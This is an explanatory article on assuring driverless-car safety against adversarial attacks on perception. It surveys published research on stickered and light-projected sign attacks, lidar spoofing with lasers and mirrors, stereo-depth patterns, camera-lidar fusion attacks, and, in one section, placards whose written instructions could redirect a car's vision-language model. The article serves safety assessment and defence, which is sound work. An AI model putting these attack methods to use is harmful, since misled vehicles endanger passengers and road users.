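# Safety assurance of driverless cars against attacks on their perception

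## Driverless cars, misread signs and the safety case

A driverless car is driven entirely by a computer system, and nobody aboard has to be ready to take over. Cameras and other sensors record the road, and machine-learned models turn those recordings into a list of signs, vehicles and people. Engineers train these models on labelled examples instead of writing out rules. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence that others can check, that such a car is safe enough for public roads.

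A stop sign with a few stickers on it is a well-known difficulty for that work. A person driving past would still see a stop sign, but an image-recognition model that Ivan Evtimov and colleagues tested classified it as a speed limit sign. In *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, the University of Waterloo engineer Czarnecki uses this result to illustrate how hard it is to know what a model has learned. The model was a research classifier and controlled no vehicle. If a driverless car relied on a similar model, what would keep it from driving through the junction, and how could its maker show beforehand that this safeguard would work?

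### Who handles a failure

SAE International, the engineering body whose scale most of the industry uses, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 0 and 1 the human does most or all of the driving. Higher levels differ mainly in who watches the road and who acts when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who handles a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
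| 2 | The system steers and sets the speed under the driver's supervision | The driver | The driver, at once |
| 3 | The system, under certain conditions | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, within stated limits | The system | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a human could reasonably drive | The system | The system |

Around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's outlook on electric cars. If a Level 2 system misreads a sign, the driver should notice and brake. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over on request. Mercedes-Benz, the first manufacturer to offer a Level 3 system, gave drivers ten seconds' warning. It left the feature out of its latest model update in early 2026. A Level 3 system asks the driver to take over only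 when it detects a problem, and it may not detect one if it misreads a sign with high confidence.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task at Level 3 and above. Three other terms describe the system's limits and what it does when it reaches them.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system can drive. Czarnecki lists time of day, type of road, geographic area, traffic and weather. Level 4 and Level 5 systems differ in their domain. As Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...* explains, a Level 4 car does all the steering, braking and deciding itself, so a company that makes its cars able to drive in snow has widened their domain but still has a Level 4 system.

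Fallback means taking over the driving task when the system malfunctions or leaves its domain. The driver does this at Level 3, and the ADS does it at Levels 4 and 5. A Level 4 fallback normally ends in a minimal risk condition, in which the vehicle has brought itself to a stable stop because it cannot safely continue. The car may stop in a parking bay, on the hard shoulder or, if it can reach nowhere better, in the traffic lane.

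Waymo's response to flooding shows how a company manages a domain in practice. In May 2026 its robotaxis encountered flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio, and the company suspended or restricted some of its operations while it worked on improvements, Engadget reports. Weather forecasts can warn a company about floods, but nothing similar warns it about altered signs. A maker could write the domain to exclude signs that someone has tampered with, but the exclusion is useful only if the car can recognize such a sign, which a successful attack prevents.

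No Level 5 system exists. Commercial Level 4 taxis run mainly in the United States and China, with services in Dubai and Abu Dhabi too. The IEA puts the fleet at 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities, after it more than doubled during 2025. Waymo had reached 14 American cities by 2 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and was expanding its service area in five markets at the end of October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In September, the Chinese developer Pony.ai and its partner Verne began carrying passengers without a driver in Zagreb, in what the companies describe as Europe's first such trials (Sia, 2026, *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb*).

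### From the sensor to the brakes

A driverless car processes data in several stages between detecting a stop sign and braking, so an attack that causes an error in one stage does not necessarily change what the car does. Designs differ between companies, but most include the following stages in some form.

A driverless car's perception starts with its sensors. Cameras record the sign as a grid of coloured pixels. Lidar measures distance and shape by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does something similar with radio waves, more coarsely, and also measures speed. Companies disagree about how much of this equipment a car needs. According to the IEA, Waymo's first commercial robotaxi carried 40 sensors, whereas Tesla relies on cameras alone. The difference matters less for traffic signs because their message is in colour and print. Lidar and radar can confirm that a plate stands at the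 roadside but add little about what is on it.

Detection identifies objects in the recordings. A model draws a box around the sign in each camera frame, assigns it a class such as "stop sign", and attaches a confidence score. Tracking then links the boxes across frames, which combines thirty detections in a second into one sign at one place and can remove an error that lasts a single frame. Next, the system compares these objects with a stored map, which may already list a stop sign at that corner. The result is a world model, a running estimate of what surrounds the car and where.

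The remaining stages use the world model without checking it against the street. Prediction estimates where other road users are heading. Planning chooses a path and a speed, in this case stopping at the line. Control converts the plan into braking force and steering angle.

Nearly all current systems use machine learning for detection, and most use it for prediction. Tracking tends to mix learned parts with older statistical filters. Locating the car on its map still relies largely on geometry, and control still uses conventional feedback methods that engineers can analyse on paper. Planning long relied on hand-written rules and optimisation, but learned planners have become common. Some developers now train one large network to handle most of the steps from camera image to chosen path, which makes the stages harder to tell apart.

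Some designs also include a processing path that uses no machine learning. Czarnecki's group gave its research car a secondary path that used lidar to mark which patches of ground ahead were occupied. The resulting grid shows that an object is there but not what it is. It can keep the car from hitting a wall that the learned detector has missed, but it may also make the car brake for a drifting plastic bag. It cannot read signs, so any protection against a misread stop sign has to come from elsewhere, such as the map.

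### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learned model give a wrong answer. Let f be the model, x an image and y the correct answer, so that normally f(x) = y. The attacker searches a set Δ of practical changes, perhaps a few stickers on a sign, for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. A more ambitious attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as a speed limit.

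The search can be efficient because an attacker can reuse a calculation from the model's training. Training involves calculating how the model's error would change if each of its internal numbers changed slightly, then adjusting those numbers to reduce the error. An attacker can apply the same calculation to the pixels of an image to find which changes would increase the error. Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated this on deep neural networks about a decade ago. Attacking a sign in the street is harder than editing an image file, because the model must keep misreading the sign as the car approaches and the distance, angle and light change. An adversarial example made in the physical world is called a physical attack.

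A car's perception can fail in several other ways, and evidence that addresses one kind of failure may be worthless against another. An ordinary perception error involves no attacker. For example, the model might miss a sign because the sun is low or a branch hangs across it. These errors occur about as often as the conditions that cause them, so a company can estimate their frequency by driving its cars a great deal.

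Damage to a sensor is different again, because the data themselves are bad. Czarnecki gives the examples of a miscalibrated camera and flies splattered across a lidar unit, and proposes that the car monitor its sensors for such changes. This monitoring would not detect the sticker attack, because the camera is working properly and accurately records a real object.

Network hacking means breaking into the car's computers, or into their links to the outside, to change software or messages. The defences against it are the standard ones in computer security, such as encryption and control over who may install an update. They do not stop an attacker who only alters a traffic sign.

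Czarnecki's list of hazards for automated driving has separate entries for sensor limitations, machine-learning errors and cyber attacks, and the industry has written separate standards for them. The altered stop sign belongs under two of these entries, because it is an attack that works by causing a machine-learning error. Safety engineers may therefore treat it as a security problem, while security engineers, finding no intrusion, may treat it as a flaw in perception.

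Nick Frosst of Google Brain pointed out that anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can simply take the sign down. This should lower estimates of how often sticker attacks will happen, but it has less bearing on what a maker has to show. A missing sign misleads human drivers too, and road authorities already treat it as a hazard and replace it. An altered sign that people still read correctly endangers only the cars that misread it, and it may stay up for weeks because nobody sees a reason to report it.

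### The safety case and its weak point

Makers bring together their reasons for thinking a vehicle safe in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators in aviation and on the railways have long asked for such documents. A safety case consists of claims, the arguments that connect them, and the evidence on which the arguments rest. A very small one might read:

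- Claim: within its operational design domain, the car stops at stop signs.
- Argument: it detects each sign in time to brake, and it always brakes for a sign that it has detected.
- Evidence: detection results from test drives and simulation, and a software analysis of the braking rule.

A real safety case has hundreds of claims, each supporting the one above it, and engineers often draw them as a tree. Czarnecki makes the same division between seeing and acting as the example. The argument about planning and control assumes a guaranteed level of perception performance, and the argument about perception must show that this guarantee holds. If a sticker causes performance to fall below that level, the analysis of the braking rule is still correct but no longer ensures anyone's safety.

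Such a guarantee needs numerical limits. In Czarnecki's sample requirement for pedestrians, the system must detect people on the roadway within 10 metres, with a delay of at most half a second, a position error of at most half a metre, and a probability of missing someone of at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The requirement holds "within ODD conditions". This qualification matters because a probability has meaning only relative to a population of situations, which here is the mix of streets, weather and people that the car will meet within its domain.

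Testing supports a claim about the average case, that for situations drawn from normal traffic the chance that f(x) ≠ y is below some small number ε. This does not rule out an attack, because an attacker changes which situations the car meets. To rule one out, the maker would need a claim about the worst case, that f(x + δ) = y for every practical change δ in Δ. A model can misread only one in a million ordinary signs even if, for almost every ordinary sign, some arrangement of stickers would make it fail.

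Suppose a fleet passes a million stop signs a day and misses one in a million. The company should expect about one missed sign a day, at a place nobody can predict. Then someone alters a single sign that the fleet's cars pass 200 times a day, and the cars miss it half the time. The fleet now misses a hundred more signs a day, all at the same junction, even though the one-in-a-million figure may have been accurate when the company put it in the safety case.

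More testing of the same kind would not have helped much, because the test scenarios come from sources that are unlikely to include attacks. Engadget reports that Waymo identifies potentially hazardous scenarios from records of human driving, its own automated test driving and expert knowledge. These sources are sensible for ordinary hazards. But records of human driving will contain few crashes caused by stickers on signs, because people can still read the signs, and test drives will include attacks only if someone has carried them out along the route. Experts can add attacks to the tests, but only those they have thought of.

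Safety engineers know that they cannot list every dangerous situation, and their methods allow for it. Czarnecki sets the target as an acceptable risk from known unsafe scenarios and an acceptable risk from unknown ones. The usual argument for the unknown ones is that if long testing turns up few surprises, those that remain are probably uncommon and the car will seldom meet them. This reasoning works for weather, wildlife and careless drivers, but an attacker deliberately looks for situations that the tests missed. After finding one, the attacker can reproduce it for as long as the stickers last, even once the safety case is complete and the cars are on the road.

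A maker can try to repair the argument by adding a claim about attackers, for instance that the car stops at a stop sign even if someone has altered it in any of a specified set of ways. Evidence can support such a claim, but the claim's value depends on how well the set matches what people will do to signs, and an attacker can choose an alteration outside the set.

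## How attacks on cameras, lidar and depth sensing work

Finding an alteration outside the maker's specified set can be quick when the target is an image model. A sign classifier computes a score for every class from the pixel values and outputs the class with the highest score. Changing one pixel value barely affects the scores, but changing all of them slightly, each in the direction that lowers the correct class's score, can give another class the highest score.

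### Why a small change can flip a classifier

The attacker's search is an optimisation. Let J be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The attacker solves:

maximise J(f(x + δ), y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The bound ε limits how much any pixel value may change, which keeps the alteration faint. For a small ε, the loss is nearly linear in each pixel value, so the attacker increases it most by shifting every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this one-step method. Later versions take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

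Small shifts in many pixel values can add up to a large effect. The classifiers in the best-known stop-sign experiment took images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If every value has the same influence on the loss, shifting them all in the harmful direction has 3,072 times the effect of shifting one. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so their combined effect is typically only about √3,072, or 55, times that of one. The planned change is therefore about 55 times as strong as equally faint noise. Camera noise resembles the random shifts, so a model can tolerate a lot of it and still fail on a faint planned pattern.

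This arithmetic assumes the model is linear, which it is not. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Outline of Deception* that adversarial changes still have no widely accepted explanation. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ask why a model does so well on ordinary test images if images that fool it are so easy to find. The usual answer is that the fooling images make up a tiny share of what a camera would ever record, yet lie close to almost every ordinary image, like thin tubes running through the space of possible pictures.

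### Making the change survive on the road

A physical attack must keep working as the car approaches, so the attacker averages over viewing conditions:

maximise 𝔼ₜ[ J(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] over δ in Δ, with t drawn from T

Here t is one viewing condition, such as a particular distance, angle and brightness, T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and 𝔼ₜ is the average over them. The attacker samples many conditions and adjusts δ to raise the average loss across the sample. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead minimises the loss for that answer. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye et al., 2017) called this method expectation over transformation and used it to make solid objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints. A pattern that must work at every distance cannot rely on fine detail visible at only one, so physical attacks generally need larger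 and more visible changes than digital ones.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues applied this idea to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), the source of the stickered stop sign that Czarnecki cites. They averaged over real photographs as well as computed distortions, confined the change to the face of the sign, and shaped it to look like graffiti. They attacked two classifiers they had built themselves. One recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs added, reached 95.7%.

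In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the stickered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the American classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while recording on a smartphone, and checked every tenth frame. The classifier gave the same wrong answer in 84.8% of those frames. The attack succeeded against the other classifier in 80% of the laboratory images and 87.5% of the frames from the car. Another sticker design, made to look like scrawled words, succeeded in only two-thirds of the laboratory images.

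The confidence scores for these wrong answers varied widely. From one steep angle, the American classifier scored the speed limit sign at 0.37 and the stop sign at 0.31, which a cautious system might treat as no answer. The other classifier often scored the wrong sign at 0.98 or 0.99, so a rule that discards low-confidence answers would not have caught those errors.

The experiment favoured the attacker because Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both models and cut the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures more loosely and at random, the share read as the speed limit the attacker intended fell to an average of 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other. The classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

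### The dispute over distance

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) doubted that such attacks mattered for cars. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they altered pictures of stop signs by standard digital methods, printed them, and photographed the prints from two distances. They tested the photographs mainly on YOLO, a detector, which has to locate a sign in a full scene as well as name it. At the shorter distance, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At three times that distance, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They concluded that a car would misread such a sign only within a narrow range of distances and would read it correctly in most frames.

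The paper's evidence was weaker than its title suggests. The digital methods it used search for a change that fools the model on a single image, so the test could not rule out attacks that average over distances. YOLO also missed nearly three-quarters of the clean signs at the longer distance, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. The one-step attack on a sign classifier became more effective with distance, as the altered signs' recognition rate relative to clean signs fell from 70% to 23%.

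In October, Lu and colleagues made a stronger case by running two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the stop-sign experiment. Both found the stickered signs about as well as real ones. The group argued that hand-cropping had made the attack look stronger than it was, because a close crop always shows the sign centred and at the same size. A detector draws its own boxes imprecisely, so the pattern shifts and changes size from frame to frame, with some of the background included. The group claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune.

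In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry printed three altered stop signs and drove past them. Two fooled the Faster R-CNN detector only occasionally, while the third, which had a much more extreme pattern, was more effective. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported stronger results with two stickers on a real sign. A newer version of the YOLO detector missed the sign in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85.0%) and in 146 of 230 outdoors (63.5%).

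Lu's group was right about the attacks that existed at the time, but wrong to predict that distance and angle would make the problem unimportant. Their distinction between classifiers and detectors is still useful for reading later results, because a high success rate against a classifier may not carry over to a system that first has to find the sign. In the outdoor test, YOLO still found the sign in more than a third of frames, and whether those detections would be enough to stop a car depends on the tracking and planning stages.

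### What the attacker wants and knows

A hiding attack keeps a system from detecting a real sign or object, while an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) tested both against YOLO and Faster R-CNN and measured success as the share of video frames in which the detector was wrong. An attacker usually has to alter or illuminate a stop sign to hide it, but can put a false sign anywhere the camera will record it. Other attacks let the system detect the sign but make it assign the wrong class. Targeted attacks, which must produce a specific wrong class, are harder than untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong class.

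An attack can also slow a detector down. Lichen Xia and colleagues at the University of Delaware fill an image with phantom objects while leaving the genuine detections in place, so the output looks normal but arrives late. In their abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security workshop, they report delays too long for real-time use.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can try many small changes and keep those that lower the score for the correct answer, though this is slower than using gradients. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, suggest that an attacker might get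 such scores through a car's debug interface, or watch the dashboard to see how the car has read a manipulated sign. Both are easier with a car the attacker owns than with a company's robotaxi.

An attacker without any access to the target can train or download a substitute model and develop an attack on that, which often transfers to the target. Models trained for the same task on similar images tend to rely on similar cues, so a pattern that misleads one may mislead another. Success rates usually drop in transfer, and Ji and colleagues describe it as inefficient and unreliable compared with direct attack. Even so, keeping the model secret gives a maker only partial protection. Cars in a fleet that all run the same software also share any weakness an attacker finds.

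### Infrared, light, patterned edges and generated signs

Recent camera attacks are designed to stay effective while being harder for people to notice. Zimmer and colleagues project near-infrared light, which people cannot see, onto a sign. Many car cameras record this light as a colour shift because manufacturers leave out the infrared filter to save money and keep the camera sensitive in the dark. The attacker has to place a light source near the sign and needs access to a classifier's output scores while designing the pattern. In outdoor tests, some from a car moving at up to 30 km/h, the success rate reached 100% under the best conditions. The equipment cost less than 50 US dollars.

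The experiments assume a car that relies on cameras alone. If the car also used a map, and the map showed a different speed limit from the altered sign, Zimmer and colleagues expect it would probably brake. That would prevent the car from speeding up in response to a false limit, but it would also let an attacker make cars brake.

Attackers can also use visible light, and *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews several such attacks. In one experiment, reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h. Other researchers used light that flickers too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so the flicker leaves stripes across the sign in the image. Some patches are inconspicuous by day and take effect only in a car's own headlights.

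An attacker can switch off a lamp once the chosen car has passed, leaving nothing for a road crew to find. The low price of the infrared set-up weakens the usual objection that light attacks need costly equipment, though not the objection that they need favourable conditions. Aim can also still be a problem. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier laser attacks on cameras needed constant adjustment, which made them difficult to use in real time.

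Ji and colleagues returned to printed patterns but confined them to the edge of the sign, leaving the number or symbol untouched. The attacker needs access to the sign and to either the target model or a similar one. Their best success rate was 90%, and they also photographed printed signs from various distances and angles. All four models they attacked were classifiers, so the 2017 objection applies and the result does not establish that a detector would miss or misread the sign.

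Image generators have changed appearing attacks, which make a detector report an object that isn't there. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-to-image model to produce designs that look like advertising or street art to a person but that sign detectors identify as a stop sign or a speed limit sign. The attacker creates the design using full knowledge of one model and relies on it to fool other models too. No one has to touch a real sign, because the design can appear on a billboard or the back of a vehicle.

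The designs succeeded in an average of 83.3% of physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting and sign types. Ma and colleagues then tried them on the sign-recognition systems of production cars from two leading brands, without access to the software, and report 97% success. These results are more relevant to real vehicles than most, although a production car's sign display is not a Level 4 driving system. They also depend on how people see the designs, since one that human drivers recognise as a stop sign is simply a fake sign. In the user study of an earlier method of generating such images, 68% of participants identified the images as ordinary traffic signs.

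Success rates in this field are hard to compare. The infrared and edge-pattern figures are best cases, the generated-sign figure is an average, and the 2017 stop-sign figures count frames for one classifier at a time. An assurance team that took the highest number from each paper would learn what is possible under conditions that favor the attacker, but not how often an attack would work on its own car.

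Attacks can also target the detection of objects other than signs. Gupta and Passerone describe physically tested posters that, when placed on the road surface, make camera-based detectors report an object standing there. In another attack, an object placed elsewhere in the scene degrades the detection of vehicles the attacker has not touched.

### False and missing lidar points

Lidar spoofing interferes with the timing that lidar uses to measure distance. A pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds has travelled 30 metres, so the unit records a surface 15 metres away. An attacker who sends laser light into the unit at the right moment creates a point where nothing exists, and other signals can make real points disappear. The attack was usually hard to carry out because the attacker had to keep a beam on a small sensor in a moving car.

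*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* describes a system that can spoof the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h from as far as 110 metres away. The attackers knew how the target unit timed its scans but did not need to know everything about its design. They could hide objects even from recent units that mark their own pulses to reject foreign ones. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the object, roughly its braking distance. At 60 km/h, a car closes from 110 metres to 20 metres in about five and a half seconds, so the attacker has to track it only for that long. The team also attacked a car running a widely used driving software package.

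Radio-frequency interference can affect a lidar unit's electronics rather than its optics. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports tests on five commercial lidar units in which interference added points, removed them or switched the unit off. The study combined simulation with physical experiments, including feasibility trials in motion. An attacker needs a suitable transmitter within range.

Other attacks send no signal. Lidar software calculates an object's position as if each pulse had travelled in a straight line, so when a mirror deflects a pulse onto a real object off to one side, the unit records a phantom behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide a real obstacle by deflecting pulses away from it so that too few return. The attacker only needs to place a mirror on or beside the road. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) introduced these attacks as a cheap alternative to lasers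 and custom-made objects. In a fuller study at the USENIX workshop in August 2026, the same team tested them on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The phantoms made the vehicle brake hard.

The team also found that current driving simulators do not model mirror reflections, and built a method for adding them to the widely used CARLA simulator. A maker that tests only in a standard simulator could run millions of scenarios without encountering this attack. The phantoms may still be detectable from physical evidence. In recordings used for *MirrorGuard* (2026), they reflected only 14 to 17% as much light as the background at the same range.

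*Invisible but Detected*, by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, exploits the shadows that objects leave in lidar data. A solid object stops pulses from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves an empty patch in the scan. The attack uses reflective material to remove ground returns, and detectors treat the false shadow as evidence of an object. *MirrorDrift* (2026) targets the car's estimate of its own position. Some cars locate themselves by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones, and moving mirrors can disturb the match until the estimate drifts. The car might then detect every object correctly but place it wrongly on the map.

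### Film over the sensor and stripes on the obstacle

An attacker with physical access to the car can alter the sensor instead of objects on the street. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) demonstrated this with a dotted sticker on the camera lens, which affects everything the camera records. A more recent version uses an optical film that bends light, so the sensor's view shifts slightly to one side. Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested it on both lidar and cameras, in simulation, in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle. Their work won the best-paper award at the 2026 USENIX workshop.

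The film hardly affected the confidence of object detection, so a monitor that looks for falling confidence would have little to detect. Vehicles and people remained recognisable, but their recorded positions moved. Lane detection and the lidar-based estimate of the car's motion got much worse, which the team says could take a car into the oncoming lane. The attack is limited because it requires physical contact. A robotaxi company could check for film whenever a car returns to its depot, but not easily while the car waits at a kerb between passengers.

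Stereo cameras measure depth without lidar. Two cameras a short distance apart record the same scene, and software finds how far each point shifts sideways between the two images. Depth is Z = F·B/d, where F is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras, and d is the shift in pixels. To find d for a pixel x in the left image, the software compares the patch around x with candidate patches in the right image and chooses the shift with the lowest matching cost, C(x, d).

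Repeating patterns make that choice ambiguous. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, *DepthVanish* (2025) gives the relation as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n. For a picket fence 15 metres away, with F·B equal to 300, the correct shift is 20 pixels. If the pickets repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 25 pixels matches almost as well and puts the fence at 12 metres, while a shift of 15 pixels puts it at 20 metres.

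The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's group at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the perception system placed part of the vehicle close enough to trigger braking, though it was actually farther away. The attacker needs to put a pattern on or near an obstacle. The group used a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test site, but the announcement gives no success rates.

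Earlier work suggests that stripes alone do not always suffice. *DepthVanish* tested a small patch with a plainly repeated pattern 7 metres away, and the estimated distance was 7.1 metres. The attack worked only after the researchers optimised the pattern's structure. Rampazzi's group found that a small patch can be enough if it is well placed, so the pattern's design and placement both seem to matter. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested patches using a ground robot with industrial cameras mounted at the height of an SUV's. The robot collected about 144 image pairs as it approached.

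A hiding attack on stereo depth aims to make an obstacle blend into the background. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers the object with a computed texture that works from many viewpoints, and reports results in simulation and with real stereo cameras. This attack is harder to carry out than one using a patch because the attacker has to cover the object itself.

Stereo errors are hard to classify as accidents or attacks, because fences and railings cause them without anyone intending harm. Rampazzi calls the result a safety problem for that reason. Ordinary test drives will include some repeating patterns, so a carmaker can find part of this weakness that way, but an attacker would choose the patterns and places that produce the largest errors.

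### Systems that combine camera and lidar

Many Level 4 cars combine several sensors, which should make deception harder because a false object in one sensor's data should be missing from another's. The evidence partly supports this. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that lidar spoofing attacks effective against lidar-only perception failed when the system also used cameras. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) used industry-grade simulators and recorded driving data to study an attacker who can corrupt one sensor in a multi-sensor vehicle. Attacks on the camera alone had limited effect, while lidar was the more critical sensor.

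Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack for systems that combine cameras and lidar. A camera gives an object's direction but only weak evidence of its distance. An object that fills a given box in the image could be anywhere in a frustum, the widening region of space that starts at the camera and passes through the edges of the box. If the attacker puts false lidar points inside the frustum of a real car, the lidar gives the wrong distance, and the camera's detection of the car is consistent with it.

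The attacker must be able to inject lidar points and know roughly where a real vehicle is, but needs no access to the perception model. A later summary, Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that the attack succeeded against six perception architectures, three of which combined camera and lidar. Three defences against lidar spoofing failed to detect the attack.

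One physical object can also mislead both camera and lidar. In a 2021 study, Yulong Cao and colleagues 3D-printed an obstacle shaped to escape detection by both sensors at once. *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) builds on that study and tests attacks of this kind in the CARLA simulator, on models that merge sensor data into a bird's-eye view of the road. Models with lidar showed only limited resilience, and attacks often transferred between model designs.

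These findings are compatible with the weak effect of camera-only attacks. Combining sensors makes attacks harder for someone who can reach only one sensor, but it helps much less when the attacker can make two sensors give matching false readings.

### Written text as an instruction

Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Such a model can recognise an unusual roadworks layout from a written notice, which older sign classifiers could not do. This ability also creates another vulnerability, because the maker's instructions and the words on a placard are both input to the same model, and nothing in the basic design guarantees that it will follow the maker's instructions and not any written on the placard.

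Attacks can also target how such models read text. Namo Asavisanu and colleagues at the University of Southern California used patterns on digital licence plates to defeat automatic plate readers and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, according to the USENIX programme. They had to compute the patterns and control the plate's display. An instruction attack instead relies on the model reading the words correctly, so the attacker may need only a message placed where the camera will record it, without gradients or special equipment.

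People could also read the message on the placard, but they would probably take it for a joke or a protest, so it might stay up. Its effect depends on what the model does in the car. If the model only describes the scene to passengers, the message can make a caption wrong, but if it chooses the manoeuvre, the message can change the car's path even when the model identifies every sign and obstacle correctly.

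## From a misread image to a missed stop

Researchers tested most of these attacks on a perception model alone and reported component-level success, the share of frames or inputs in which the model fails. A safety case depends on system-level success, the share of runs in which the vehicle or its sign-recognition function ends up doing the wrong thing. The two rates can differ widely because a car records dozens of frames of a stop sign as it approaches and can still stop correctly after misreading many of them.

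### One approach, frame by frame

A car travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, with a camera that records 20 frames a second, moves about 67 centimetres between frames. As the car approaches a stop sign beside the stop line, the sign is small in the early frames, and its width in the image doubles between 40 metres and 20 metres away.

Suppose the detector first finds the sign at 40 metres. Detectors often report objects that are gone in the next frame, so the planner does not react until the tracker has created a track, a lasting record of one object. The tracker creates a track only after H detections in a row and deletes it only after R misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. With those settings, the track exists by the time the car is 38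 metres away, and the planner has a line to stop at.

The car must start braking while it still has room. At speed v and a steady deceleration a, it needs a distance of:

d = v² / 2a

Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 15 metres. Braking gently, at 3.4, it needs 26.

To make this car cross the line, an attacker has to ensure that the planner has no track when the car is 15 metres from the line, its last chance to brake. The camera records about 34 frames between the creation of the track and that point. Up to five frames in a row without a detection have no effect. Six in a row, which span 0.3 seconds and four metres of road, delete the track, but four detections in a row restore it.

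The order of the misses therefore matters as well as their number. An attack that hides the sign in every second frame scores 50%. If it starts at the first sighting, the tracker never gets the four detections in a row it needs to create a track. If it starts once the track exists, the tracker never gets the six misses in a row it needs to delete the track, and the car stops as usual.

Some trackers keep a lost sign much longer. One research setting, R = 40, keeps it for two seconds, or 27 metres at this speed. The track created at 38 metres would then last until the car was 11 metres away, even if the detector never found the sign again. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attack on detection alone must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to significantly affect what the car perceives.

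Misses in the last 15 metres come too late to prevent the car from starting to brake, but they can still cut the braking short. If the tracker deletes the sign while the car is slowing down, the planner's input no longer includes a sign that requires a stop.

### Ten runs at each speed

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks survive this process. They call their work the first measurement study of the question, although some of them had already published a smaller case study. They printed full-size altered signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4. They ran four detectors (three versions of YOLO and one of Faster R-CNN) on the footage and measured how often each found the sign in each of nine distance bands.

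The researchers fed these rates into SVL, a driving simulator, set on a San Francisco street at noon on a sunny day. Each time the simulated car should have detected the sign, the program randomly kept or dropped the detection at the rate measured for that distance. The rest of the car ran a working driving system, with a standard tracker, a lane-following planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot, a Level 2 system. The researchers made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, varying the starting position, and counted a violation whenever the car crossed the stop line.

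None of the attacks caused a violation, although the most successful had fooled its detector 71.2% of the time. That figure is an average over nine distance bands, five of them beyond 20 metres, where this detector, the old YOLO v2, found almost no signs. By the same calculation, YOLO v2 missed an unaltered sign about 66% of the time. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack had most of its real effect in the last few metres, after the car had to decide whether to stop.

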